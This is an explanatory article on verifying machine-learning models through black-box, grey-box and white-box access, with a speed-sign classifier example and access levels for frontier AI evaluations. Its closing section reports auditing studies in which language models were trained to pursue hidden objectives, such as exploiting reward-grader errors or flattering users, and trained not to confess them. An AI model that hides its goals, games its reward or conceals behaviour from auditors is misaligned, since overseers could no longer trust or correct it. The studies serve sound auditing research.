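# Verifying Machine-Learning Models Against Safety and Security Requirements Without Access to Their Internals

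## What can be verified by queries alone

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to data, that takes an input, such as an image, a set of sensor readings or a sentence, and returns an output. Verifying a model means establishing that it meets a stated requirement, for instance that a network advising pilots never ranks a hard turn as the worst option when another aircraft is heading straight for them. Black-box verification means trying to do this only by sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. A single query can settle some claims about a model, while others remain unsettled even after a trillion queries.

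People often confuse verification with validation and testing. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual engineering distinction, in which verification checks a system against its specifications and validation checks that it meets its users' operational needs. A collision-avoidance network could pass verification but fail validation if its specification omitted a kind of encounter that pilots meet. Testing means running the model on some inputs and recording its performance. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) calls testing necessary but not sufficient, since a figure such as accuracy describes performance on the inputs tried and guarantees nothing about the rest. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies, instead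 treats testing as the "traditional" kind of verification and reserves "formal verification" for mathematical methods that give guarantees. The narrower sense is more useful here, with verification meaning a method that settles whether a precise claim about the model is true and gives a reason to believe the answer, whether or not it involves running inputs.

The methods a verifier can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the verifier can only send inputs and read what the ordinary interface returns. Grey-box access adds some further information or access, such as token probabilities (the probability the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text), the architecture, or a version with safeguards off. White-box access is full access to the model's weights (its learned parameters), activations (its intermediate results) and gradients (the rates at which its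 outputs respond to small changes in its inputs or weights).

### Three conclusions and the evidence for each

A requirement has to become precise before anyone can check it. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, give the standard form. Write φ for the set of inputs that the claim covers, ψ for the set of acceptable outputs and N(x) for the network's output on input x. The claim is then:

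for every x in φ, N(x) is in ψ.

One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The input set φ contains the encounters in which the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the controlled aircraft, and the output set ψ excludes any output that ranks "strong left" or "strong right" as the worst option. Together, φ and ψ make up a property. An input in φ whose output falls outside ψ is a violation, or counterexample.

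The easiest conclusion to establish with queries alone is that a violation exists, because one input is enough and anyone with black-box access can run it again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked in an annual contest between tools that verify neural networks. The organisers reran every claimed counterexample through the network on a fixed software set-up and ignored the output the tool had recorded. A late bug in one tool, Agate, corrupted the counterexamples it printed, and the organisers marked 955 of its answers as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. Reruns can still be inconclusive in close cases, because computers round their arithmetic and two programs can disagree in the last digits. If an output missed being a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its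 points, but the organisers did not use the result against a rival that claimed to have proved the property.

A universal claim is a claim that the property holds on every input in a stated set. Evidence for it must account for all of those inputs, including any that nobody ran. A long search that finds no failures is therefore not enough. Brix and colleagues note that an unsuccessful adversarial attack, which is a search for inputs that make a model fail, does not imply that the property holds.

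The rate claim lies between the two. It is true if violations occur on at most a stated fraction of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The verifier tests it by drawing a random sample from that distribution and counting the violations. Beforehand, the verifier sets a threshold, which is the highest acceptable violation rate, and a confidence, which is one minus the allowed probability that the procedure wrongly accepts a worse model. For example, the verifier might conclude with 99% confidence that the network fails in at most one in 10,000 of the encounters that a given traffic simulator generates. This result does not bound the failure rate on encounters from a different simulator, and it is little help against an opponent who deliberately chooses the encounter.

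### One bad input among N

Why can't enough queries turn into a universal claim? Suppose that the set contains N inputs, that exactly one of them violates the property, and that the verifier knows nothing about the model that would favour one place over another. The verifier draws q different inputs at random and runs them all. Write C(N, q) for the number of ways to choose q things from N. All C(N, q) samples are equally likely. The samples that include the bad input number C(N − 1, q − 1), because the bad input fills one place and the other q − 1 come from the remaining N − 1. The probability of finding the violation is therefore

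C(N − 1, q − 1) / C(N, q) = q/N.

A 32-bit input can take 2³², or about 4.3 billion, values. If a model fails on only one of them, a verifier who tries a million different inputs has about a 0.02% chance of finding it. An even chance requires over two billion queries.

A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true. However it chooses its queries, a sound verifier with black-box access and no other knowledge of the model can certify that a property holds on every input only after running every input. Suppose there are N possible inputs, and compare a model that satisfies the property on all of them with N flawed copies, each identical to it except at one input, different for each copy, where the copy violates the property. If the verifier queries the good model on q inputs, N − q of the flawed copies would have returned the same answers, so a verifier that certifies the good model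 on this evidence would also certify those copies. Using earlier answers to choose the next query does not help, because those copies match the good model's answers at every step. The verifier rules out the last flawed copy only when q reaches N.

Querying a model on every possible 32-bit input is feasible and takes about 50 days at a thousand queries a second. Most inputs are far larger. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 colour values, and if each value may stay the same or move one step up or down, that single image has 3³⁰⁷² possible versions, a number with 1,466 digits. Exhaustive querying also requires the model to give the same answer each time it receives the same input. Huang and colleagues point out that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can return different outputs for identical inputs, so querying such a model once on every input would not settle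 whether it meets a requirement.

Queries can therefore establish a claim about every input in a set only if one of three conditions holds. The first is that the set is small enough to test every input. The second is that the verifier has grounds for an assumption about the model, such as a known Lipschitz constant. This constant limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, so one answer also constrains the outputs for nearby inputs. If neither condition holds, the third option is for an engineer to change the model, for example by wrapping it in a simple program that blocks unacceptable outputs. The verifier can make the claim about the wrapped system.

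None of this affects claims about how often a model violates a requirement. One bad value among 4.3 billion is a violation rate of about 0.00000002%, well below any threshold that a sample of ordinary size could support, so a sample can miss that value without being misleading about the rate.

SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, draws universal claims from queries alone. It spreads sample points evenly over the allowed inputs, picks out the regions where the outputs are most extreme and searches onwards from there, on the premise that violations are most likely near an extreme. Any violation it finds is real. If the range of outputs it has observed excludes a violation, it reports that the property holds. Das calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider. Ladner and colleagues credited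 204 of them as correct, all but one on networks with at most five inputs. They marked two of the tool's answers wrong, both on a benchmark of image-generating networks, where SobolBox found ten violations and the winning tool found twelve. SobolBox also reported that nine properties held on that benchmark, while no other tool proved more than eight, and the ninth report earned points only because nobody produced a counterexample.

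According to the counting argument, some assumption is necessary, and the premise about extremes served rather well as that assumption on small inputs. But Das could not have worked out in advance, from the answers alone, where it would fail. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers where the leading tools found 662 violations, SobolBox found 203 within the limit of 20 seconds each and gave no verdict on the others.

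### What access to the weights adds

White-box formal verification avoids the counting argument because it uses the model's weights. The tool takes a whole region of inputs and computes, layer by layer, bounds that must contain every output the region can produce. If the bounds exclude a violation, the property holds for every input in the region. If they are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one, a method called branch and bound. The strongest tools of 2026 run this combination on graphics processors. The winner of that year's VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, was α,β-CROWN. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and the organisers marked one of its answers wrong. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters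 (fitted numbers), on which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Each property was that the classification of a particular image stays the same under small changes, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Dolcetti and colleagues' range of a few hundred to a few million parameters fits most of the competition's networks but not VGGNet16, which has been included since 2022. The competition is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and a year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

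### Why anyone works without the internals

Proofs of that strength require the weights, which the verifier often cannot get. Companies sell many models through an interface, where the customer sends and receives text while the weights stay on the company's machines. The weights are expensive to train, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying the company, so the company has an obvious reason to treat them as a trade secret and refuse to share them with a customer or an outside auditor. Dolcetti and colleagues say language models are hard to verify because they are closed source and have so many parameters. A hospital or bank that buys such a model still has to decide whether it meets the requirement, and the model's answers to queries may be the only evidence the buyer can gather for itself.

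Having the weights would not always help, because proof methods have not kept up with the size of models. Current tools can prove properties of a network with 138 million parameters, VGGNet16, but only that certain small changes to certain images make no difference. The kind of network matters as much as its size. The same competition included two small vision transformers, image classifiers built on the architecture that language models also use. Each had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, roughly a two-thousandth as many as VGGNet16, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties. The comparison is slightly unfair to the tools, because the benchmark's designers had removed the problems that a basic method could already prove. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved, but that result needs confirmation. The designers had also removed the images for which an attack succeeded, so there would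 seldom have been a counterexample to expose a false proof, and the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers wrong on other benchmarks.

Running time is a further obstacle, even for networks trained with verification in mind. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the 2026 benchmarks, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems for six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It ran out of time on 2,994 problems, including 14% of those for the worst classifier.

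Language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16. In the competition's sentence-classification benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, but the tools verify only a separate classifier of about 4,000 parameters that reads 30 of those numbers. Huang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that white-box techniques would not work in practice at the scale of language models and that research should turn to black-box ones. The results of 2026 give little reason to revise that conclusion, and Newcomb lists scalability among the persistent gaps in the literature up to mid-2025. Some makers of white-box tools have moved partly towards black-box methods. For larger networks, Vanderbilt University's NNV offers a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets bounds from a sample of the model's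 behaviour. NNV's developers state that this method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

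## Turning a requirement into a claim that can be checked

Suppose a carmaker buys an online service that takes a photograph of a speed-limit sign and returns a label such as "50" or "80". The carmaker requires the service to read signs reliably, but nobody can verify this until the requirement specifies which signs, in what weather, how many mistakes are too many, and whether anyone is trying to cause them. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson use the term "requirement encoding" for turning a requirement into tests and mathematical properties. These properties have to matter in the setting where the model will be used. For a self-driving car, they note, robustness to changes in the weather is more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast.

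In this invented example, the carmaker might settle on five requirements:

- R1: the label stays the same when every colour value in a photograph shifts by the same whole number of brightness levels, up to 50 in either direction.
- R2: the label stays the same when the photograph rotates by up to 10 degrees in either direction.
- R3: the service misreads at most 1 sign in 1,000 under a stated distribution of weather, and the verifier must establish this with 95% confidence.
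- R4: no attacker can change the label by altering a photograph within a stated pixel distance, which limits how far each colour value may move.
- R5: the service that answers customers' cars runs the version of the model that the verifier tested.

R1, R2 and R4 are universal claims, and R3 is a rate claim. R5 concerns the supplier's computers, but evidence for the other four gives a driver little assurance unless R5 holds.

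### What the claim has to pin down

The claim must first define the set of inputs, which R1 does only in part. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a value of 230 cannot rise by 50, and the carmaker has to say that it stops at 255. Each photograph then has 101 versions, counting the original, and a verifier can query them all. But the result covers only the photographs on the verifier's list, because nobody can list every possible photograph of a sign. R2 is harder to define because there are infinitely many angles between 0 and 10 degrees. The result also depends on how the rotation software computes the rotated pixels and fills the empty corners, so the claim should name the software.

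*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021) sets tests for intelligent speed assistance, a system that shows drivers the speed limit and warns them or slows the car when they exceed it. In the version of September 2023, a system has to recognise signs only under listed conditions. The sign must have the standard design and position, without significant damage, vandalism or anything covering it. The system must have a clear view of the sign for at least a second, and there must be no fog, heavy rain or snow that affects visibility, so a system can comply even if it misreads every sign in a snowstorm.

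For a rate claim such as R3, the carmaker must also state the distribution. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) takes it from the operational profile, a standard idea in software engineering. Write Op(x) for the probability that x is the next input the system meets, and let I(x) be 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. The probability of a misclassification is then

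λ = the sum over all x of I(x) × Op(x).

Engineers seldom know Op. Developers often collect roughly equal numbers of training photographs for each kind of sign, but some signs are more common on the road than others, so a random draw from the training data would give the wrong weights. The European rule sets the mixture by requiring a 400-kilometre test drive with at least 25% of the distance on each of urban roads, other roads and motorways, and at least 15% in darkness. The manufacturer, the testers and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand, so the drive is not a random sample of European roads.

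The carmaker next has to define the yes-or-no test on the output, including whether "no sign found" counts as a misreading and whether all misreadings count equally. Reading 80 as 50 slows the car down, while reading 50 as 80 may speed it up. Similarly, in the same paper on reliability, labelling a red traffic light green is a safety matter, while labelling a green one red only hurts performance. The European rule is based on distance rather than the number of signs. It requires the system to have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% on each type of road, so one misread sign at the start of a long motorway stretch can count against the system more than several in a town.

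R3's threshold of 1 in 1,000 is much stricter than the European pass mark of 90%, but the European system leaves the driver responsible and lets the driver override it. R3 also states a confidence level, whereas the European test compares one measured percentage with the pass mark. A system that would be right on 89% of all roads could therefore pass the European test on a favourable route. Reaching R3's 95% confidence requires a random sample of about 3,000 photographs, even if the service misreads none of them.

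Finally, the claim must name the exact version of the model. A supplier can replace the model behind an interface at any time, and the answers already collected are then evidence only about the old model. Digital maps pose a milder form of this problem because they go out of date. The European Commission requires the version of the map data to be easy to check, and the manufacturer must keep the system up to the 90% standard for at least 14 years.

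### Accidents and attackers

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which deals with unintentional failures, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. For a verifier, the practical difference is whether someone chooses the input to make the model fail. In R3 the input depends on the weather, which does not change in response to the model's weaknesses. In R4 an attacker chooses the input, possibly after studying the model, and needs only one within reach that causes a failure.

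A low violation rate can satisfy a safety requirement but fail a security one. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker may be able to trigger a failure every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million times. They conclude that probabilities estimated from past failures work fairly well for accidents but poorly for attacks, because attackers change their methods.

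An image classifier can withstand most small random changes to its inputs and still fail under deliberate attack. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, a common network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, the network kept the right label under 97.64% of small random changes to images it had classified correctly. Under the strongest attack they tried, its accuracy was 0.0%. The attack score also counts images the network misclassified before any attack, but these were only about 5% of the test set, too few to explain the difference. Training on randomly altered images raised the first figure to 99.12%, but accuracy under attack stayed at 0.0%. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the same pattern from earlier research.

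Training on images altered by an attack did better on both measures, with 99.63% under random changes and 46.34% under the strongest attack, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.85% to 83.83%. The 46.34% is not a guarantee, because a stronger attack might lower it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise, requiring a model to withstand most alterations instead of all of them. This is a sensible aim against random noise, but it is a rate claim and would not establish R4.

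A security requirement needs a threat model, meaning what the attacker knows, what they control and what resources they have. R4 assumes an attacker who can make small changes to the digital photograph between the camera and the service, which may be an unrealistic amount of control. An attacker could instead put a sticker on the sign, changing a few parts of it by far more than the pixel distance allows, and this could work even if R4 is true. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Machine learning principles* that nobody can guarantee complete security because attackers keep developing new techniques. It advises designers to work out what would happen to the whole system if the model's error rate suddenly rose, whether by accident or through an attack, and how they would notice.

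### From a system budget to a threshold

R3's figure of 1 in 1,000 should be justified, ideally by the harm that the whole system may cause. To derive the figure from that harm, engineers have to convert between units. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), safety engineers and machine-learning specialists both work with probabilities but often define the key terms differently. A safety engineer may count events per hour of operation, while a developer counts errors per image.

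Let H be the number of harmful events that the system may cause per hour, D the number of signs the car meets per hour, and p the probability that the classifier misreads a sign. A later check, such as a comparison with a digital map, catches a fraction c of the misreadings. Treat every misreading that slips through as harmful, which is pessimistic. The system then causes D × p × (1 − c) harmful events an hour on average, and staying within the budget requires

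p ≤ H / (D × (1 − c)).

If at most 10⁻⁷ harmful events are allowed an hour, the model reads 60 signs an hour, and a check catches 99% of its errors, then the probability p of misreading a sign may be at most 10⁻⁷ / (60 × 0.01), or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. This is one misreading in six million signs. Without the check, the limit would be one in 600 million. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) gives the same calculation as P > 1 − L/D, where P is the required probability of a correct output, L is the number of dangerous failures allowed per hour, and D is the number of outputs per hour. Here D is 60 and L is 10⁻⁵, because only one misreading in a hundred gets past the check and causes harm.

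R3 falls far short of this budget. A classifier that misreads 1 sign in 1,000 makes an error about every 17 hours of driving. With the 99% check, it causes a harmful event about every 1,700 hours, 6,000 times as often as the budget allows. The carmaker could demand a far better classifier, but confirming an error rate of one in six million would take a vast number of queries. It could instead keep R3 and add checks until only one misreading in 600,000 gets through. Engineers in the car industry already spread requirements across components in this way. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one practitioner described running several algorithms and sensors in parallel to get reasonable requirements for each component.

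All of this multiplication assumes independence. The check must catch 99% of the errors that the classifier actually makes, and testing the check on other errors shows this only if the two fail independently. Say that half the misreadings happen in fog and the check catches only half of those. It then misses about 25% of all misreadings instead of 1%, and the permitted error rate falls from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6.5 × 10⁻⁹. Morikawa and Matsubara therefore require a safety monitor to be sufficiently independent of the model, and they ask engineers to look for causes that could disable both. An attacker who can defeat both with the same altered photograph is one such cause, and neither percentage applies to that attack.

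Setting the budget means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the rules for doing so differ by country and industry. French railway law, for instance, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

### An aviation proposal based on measured performance

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) covers every step from identifying a hazard to measuring a failure rate. Aviation rules for ordinary software expect engineers to trace each requirement to lines of code, which is impossible when the behaviour depends on millions of learned parameters. Durand, Dubois and Moss "choose not to open the AI black box" and propose to certify the model on its performance instead, because, they argue, designs are too numerous and change too fast for regulators to approve each one.

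An applicant first lists the conditions in which the model will operate and the expected proportion of each. A hazard analysis then sets a permitted probability of failure for each function of the aircraft. In an illustrative table for a network that finds the runway in camera images, a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic and may occur in at most one approach in a billion. Failing to detect the runway is a lesser hazard and may occur in at most one approach in 10,000. Other instruments also guide the aircraft, and separate monitors check the network's answer.

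The demonstration described the conditions by two numbers, the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, each with a stated distribution. A search program picked informative combinations, ran the network on them and estimated the failure probability from the pattern of successes and failures. The search was deliberately stopped early, after 33 rounds, to show what happens when a model misses its target. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the limit. The applicant could improve the network, or narrow the claim by switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it could meet the limit, according to the paper. Under the assumed distribution, about 18% of cases lie further out, so narrowing the claim would give up that part of the operating range. The narrower claim is legitimate as long as the aircraft ignores the detector beyond 2 nautical miles.

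The limit applies to a whole approach, but each test case is only one of the many positions an aircraft passes through on its way down. Comparing the two figures requires a rule for how many missed images count as a missed runway. Durand and colleagues also acknowledge that the European aviation regulator, EASA, considers a failure estimate necessary but insufficient.

The scheme covers only deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same input and do not keep learning in service. It treats the model as a black box when measuring it, but the applicant still has to record the model's architecture and weights so that everyone knows which model passed. The carmaker who buys sign readings over the internet has no such record, so R5 has to be a separate requirement.

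### When nobody knows the right answer

Measuring R3 requires knowing what each sign really shows. A carmaker may have millions of photographs from its cars but labels for only a few of them. Software testers use the term "test oracle" for a way to tell whether an output is correct, and *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022) describes the lack of one as a common problem for machine-learning programs.

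Testers who do not know the correct output can often use a metamorphic relation, a required relation between the outputs for two or more related inputs. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives the example sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who does not know the sine of 1 can still run a program on 1 and on π − 1, and if the answers differ by more than rounding error, the program is faulty. R1 and R2 work the same way. The verifier queries the service with a photograph, then with a brighter or rotated copy, and compares the labels. If they differ, at least one is wrong, though the comparison does not show which.

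Murphy and colleagues, whose work the 2022 paper recounts, proposed six such relations, and testing with them found bugs in three machine-learning tools. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) lists 21 relations for such systems. It also distinguishes properties that a correct program must have from those that people only expect of it. This distinction matters when choosing the limits of R2. A sign tilted by 10 degrees keeps its meaning, but an upside-down 60 looks like 09, so a label that changes under a half turn would not prove that the service is faulty.

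### How a bad model can pass

A service that answers "50" to every photograph satisfies R1, R2 and R4, because its label never changes under any brightness, rotation or attack. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* gives the example of a classifier that calls everything a dog, and replaces robustness with "astuteness", which requires the label to be correct as well as stable. The carmaker can repair R1 in the same way by requiring the right label on all 101 versions of a photograph. A person has to label only the original, because changing the brightness does not change the correct label. Zhang and colleagues similarly exclude images that a model misclassifies before any change when they measure its resistance to random changes. They found that published code for an earlier training method appeared to include such images in one of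 its scores.

R3 would catch the service that always answers "50" if other signs are common enough in the stated distribution, but an average can hide a concentrated failure. If one sign in 2,000 shows a limit of 130, a service could misread all of those signs and still meet R3. The European rule guards against this by setting a separate minimum for each type of road. On a route where towns make up a quarter of the distance, a system that is wrong for 40% of the urban distance and perfect elsewhere scores exactly 90% overall, and it fails only because it misses the 80% minimum for urban roads. The carmaker could likewise set a maximum error rate for each speed limit and each kind of weather, though the verifier would then need a large enough sample of each.

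## What grey-box access adds to black-box access

The carmaker that buys the sign-reading service gets one label for each photograph. The supplier could provide more without handing over the weights, such as the scores behind each label, a description of the network, or a version with its safeguards off. Most of these additions help with only some of the requirements R1 to R5.

### What people mean by "grey-box"

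Software testers call a test grey-box when the tester knows part of the program's design or code. The term is narrower in fuzzing, which runs a program on vast numbers of generated inputs. A grey-box fuzzer records which branches of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new branches, and alters those to make more. This feedback is of little use for testing a neural network, which runs almost the same code on every input. In model checking, which explores the states a system can reach, a grey-box system is one where the verifier knows the design of some components and can only query the rest.

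AI evaluators use "grey-box" differently again. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines grey-box access as limited access to a model's inner workings, such as some activations or the token probabilities. It classes source code, documentation and training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access. A verifier who has read half the source code but can only query the model therefore has grey-box access in the software tester's sense but not in this one. Casper and colleagues nevertheless say their terms follow the literature on security and software testing.

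Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide the access levels differently. They count reading a model's raw reasoning text, or querying a version without safety training, as black-box access. They count fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or something close to it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopt Charnock's three levels but move raw reasoning text and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) from the first level, AL1, to the second. A developer who promises "AL1 access" would therefore have to provide the reasoning text under Charnock's definition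 but not under RUSI's.

A simpler definition counts any partial access beyond the ordinary interface as grey-box, though the same output can then be black-box for one service and grey-box for another. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model acts as the auditor, sending patient data and receiving log-odds, a finely graded measure of predicted risk. This is black-box access if doctors see the same number, but grey-box access if they see only "high" or "low".

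### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues wrote their levels for outside organisations that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Each level covers what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses and how long the evaluation lasts. Each also includes everything in the level below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
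| Model access | Queries before release; copies saved during training; versions without safety training; raw reasoning text; input and output filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of sampling method; token probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and raw token scores; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; full access to the filters |
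| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; topics with both harmless and harmful uses; intended behaviour; areas that fine-tuning and safety training covered | Nothing | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the developer selected and filtered them |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Settings for tools and data connections; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
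| Internal evaluations | Statements about the runs, including conflicting results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | List of measures; design and measured performance of the filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety datasets; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No increase | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. They match the three levels to the phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This match is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the code allows others.

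The access-level labels are less precise than the table. AL1 is described as providing "minimal information", yet it includes the design of the safety filters. Charnock and colleagues also say that AL1 evaluators have too little time to design their own tests, but the table lists the same 20-day minimum for AL1 and AL2. In practice, evaluators have had far less time. According to the same paper, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried AL3's white-box access on a closed model.

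### What each addition is good for

A sign classifier usually computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. For an image x, let M(x) be the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels, so the returned label is correct when M(x) is positive. A verifier who sees only labels learns only whether M is positive, and slightly changing one colour value seldom changes the label. A verifier who sees the scores can measure how each change affects M and choose changes that lower it towards a violation. For a 32 by 32 colour image, estimating the slope of M with respect to every colour value takes 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for a small change to each of its 3,072 values. A verifier with the weights can compute all those slopes in one backward pass through the network. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box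 and grey-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones.

Scores alone cannot prove a universal claim, for the same reason that labels cannot, but they can support a proof when the verifier also knows the architecture. Suppose a hospital's risk model is a logistic regression with 20 inputs, and p is the risk it predicts. The model's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are

b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₀x₂₀.

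The verifier knows that the hospital's model is linear with 20 inputs, so setting every input to zero returns the intercept, b₀. Setting one input to 1 and the rest to zero returns b₀ plus that input's coefficient. After 21 queries the verifier has the whole model and can prove, for example, that higher blood pressure never lowers the predicted risk, which is true exactly when the blood pressure coefficient is not negative. If the hospital's software returned only "high" or "low", 21 answers would not be enough to determine the 21 coefficients. A network with millions of weights is harder to recover, but knowing its architecture still rules out most of the functions that could have produced the answers.

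Knowing the architecture can even establish whether R1 holds for untested photographs. If the service starts by subtracting each photograph's average brightness, shifting every colour value by the same amount changes neither the network's input nor the label. This holds for every photograph in which the shift pushes no value below 0 or above 255. The argument depends on the supplier's description being true, which queries may disprove but cannot confirm.

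Token probabilities can make a rate claim cheaper when a language model gives varying answers. Let p(x) be the chance of an unacceptable answer to prompt x, and μ the average of p(x) over the stated distribution of prompts. A verifier who draws n prompts and reads one answer to each gets an estimate of μ with variance μ(1 − μ)/n. If the verifier can read p(x) directly, the variance is Var(p)/n. The two are related by

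μ(1 − μ) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p),

where E means the average over prompts. The saving is the term E[p(1 − p)], the randomness within each prompt. If every prompt fails one time in ten, reading the probabilities removes all of the variance. If one prompt in ten always fails and the rest never do, it removes none. For an image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same photograph, scores therefore do not reduce the sample that R3 needs in a plain random test. The method also works best for short answers such as "yes" or "no". The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, and there are usually too many unacceptable long answers to add up.

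Switching off safeguards lets the verifier test parts of a system separately. If an output filter stops 999 of every 1,000 unacceptable answers, a verifier querying the filtered service sees only one of them. With the filter off, the verifier sees all 1,000. A violation found this way is a failure of the unfiltered model, so the verifier has to send the same input through the full service to show that the service fails too. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with documented weaknesses and the filters' scores.

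A failure in a fine-tuned copy can show what the original model has learned but no longer displays. It doesn't show that the original violates a requirement, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This vulnerability matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or when someone might steal it.

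Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps the verifier interpret a result. For example, this text can show whether a model failed a dangerous task because it could not do it or because it declined to. The reasoning is weaker evidence than the answers, since it does not always match how the model reached them.

Information about training can show whether a test result is reliable. If the carmaker's 3,000 test photographs were also in the supplier's training data, the measured error rate will probably be too low, and only someone who knows the training data can tell. This information can also help testers choose which inputs to try first, such as snow-covered signs if the training set has none.

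| Addition | R1: brightness | R2: rotation | R3: error rate | R4: attacker | R5: same version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | Find failing photographs sooner | Cover the angles between tests, given a limit on how fast scores change | No saving on a plain random sample if answers never vary | Cheaper attacks; a proof if a Lipschitz constant is known | Can expose a swap that leaves the labels unchanged |
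| Token probabilities, if the service is a language model | As for scores | As for scores | Smaller sample if answers vary | As for scores | As for scores |
| Architecture | May cover untested photographs | Fewer distinct images if the service shrinks photographs | No help | Better-aimed attacks | No help |
| Reasoning text, if there is any | Hints at causes | Hints at causes | Hints at causes | Hints at weaknesses | No help |
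| Safeguards off | Exposes failures that a filter hides | Exposes failures that a filter hides | Separate rates for model and filter | Shows which part the attack defeats | No help |
| Fine-tuning | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Training information | Suggests photographs to try | Suggests angles to try | Reveals overlap with the test photographs | Suggests hidden triggers to try | No help |

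### Experiments with different levels of access

Some experiments have measured how much access matters by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the automated systems that grade answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This is weak evidence that deeper access helps, because even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the single failure would fall to the query-only team. The successful teams all had both the weights and the training data, so the result also cannot show which mattered more.

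In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in total. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor and investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

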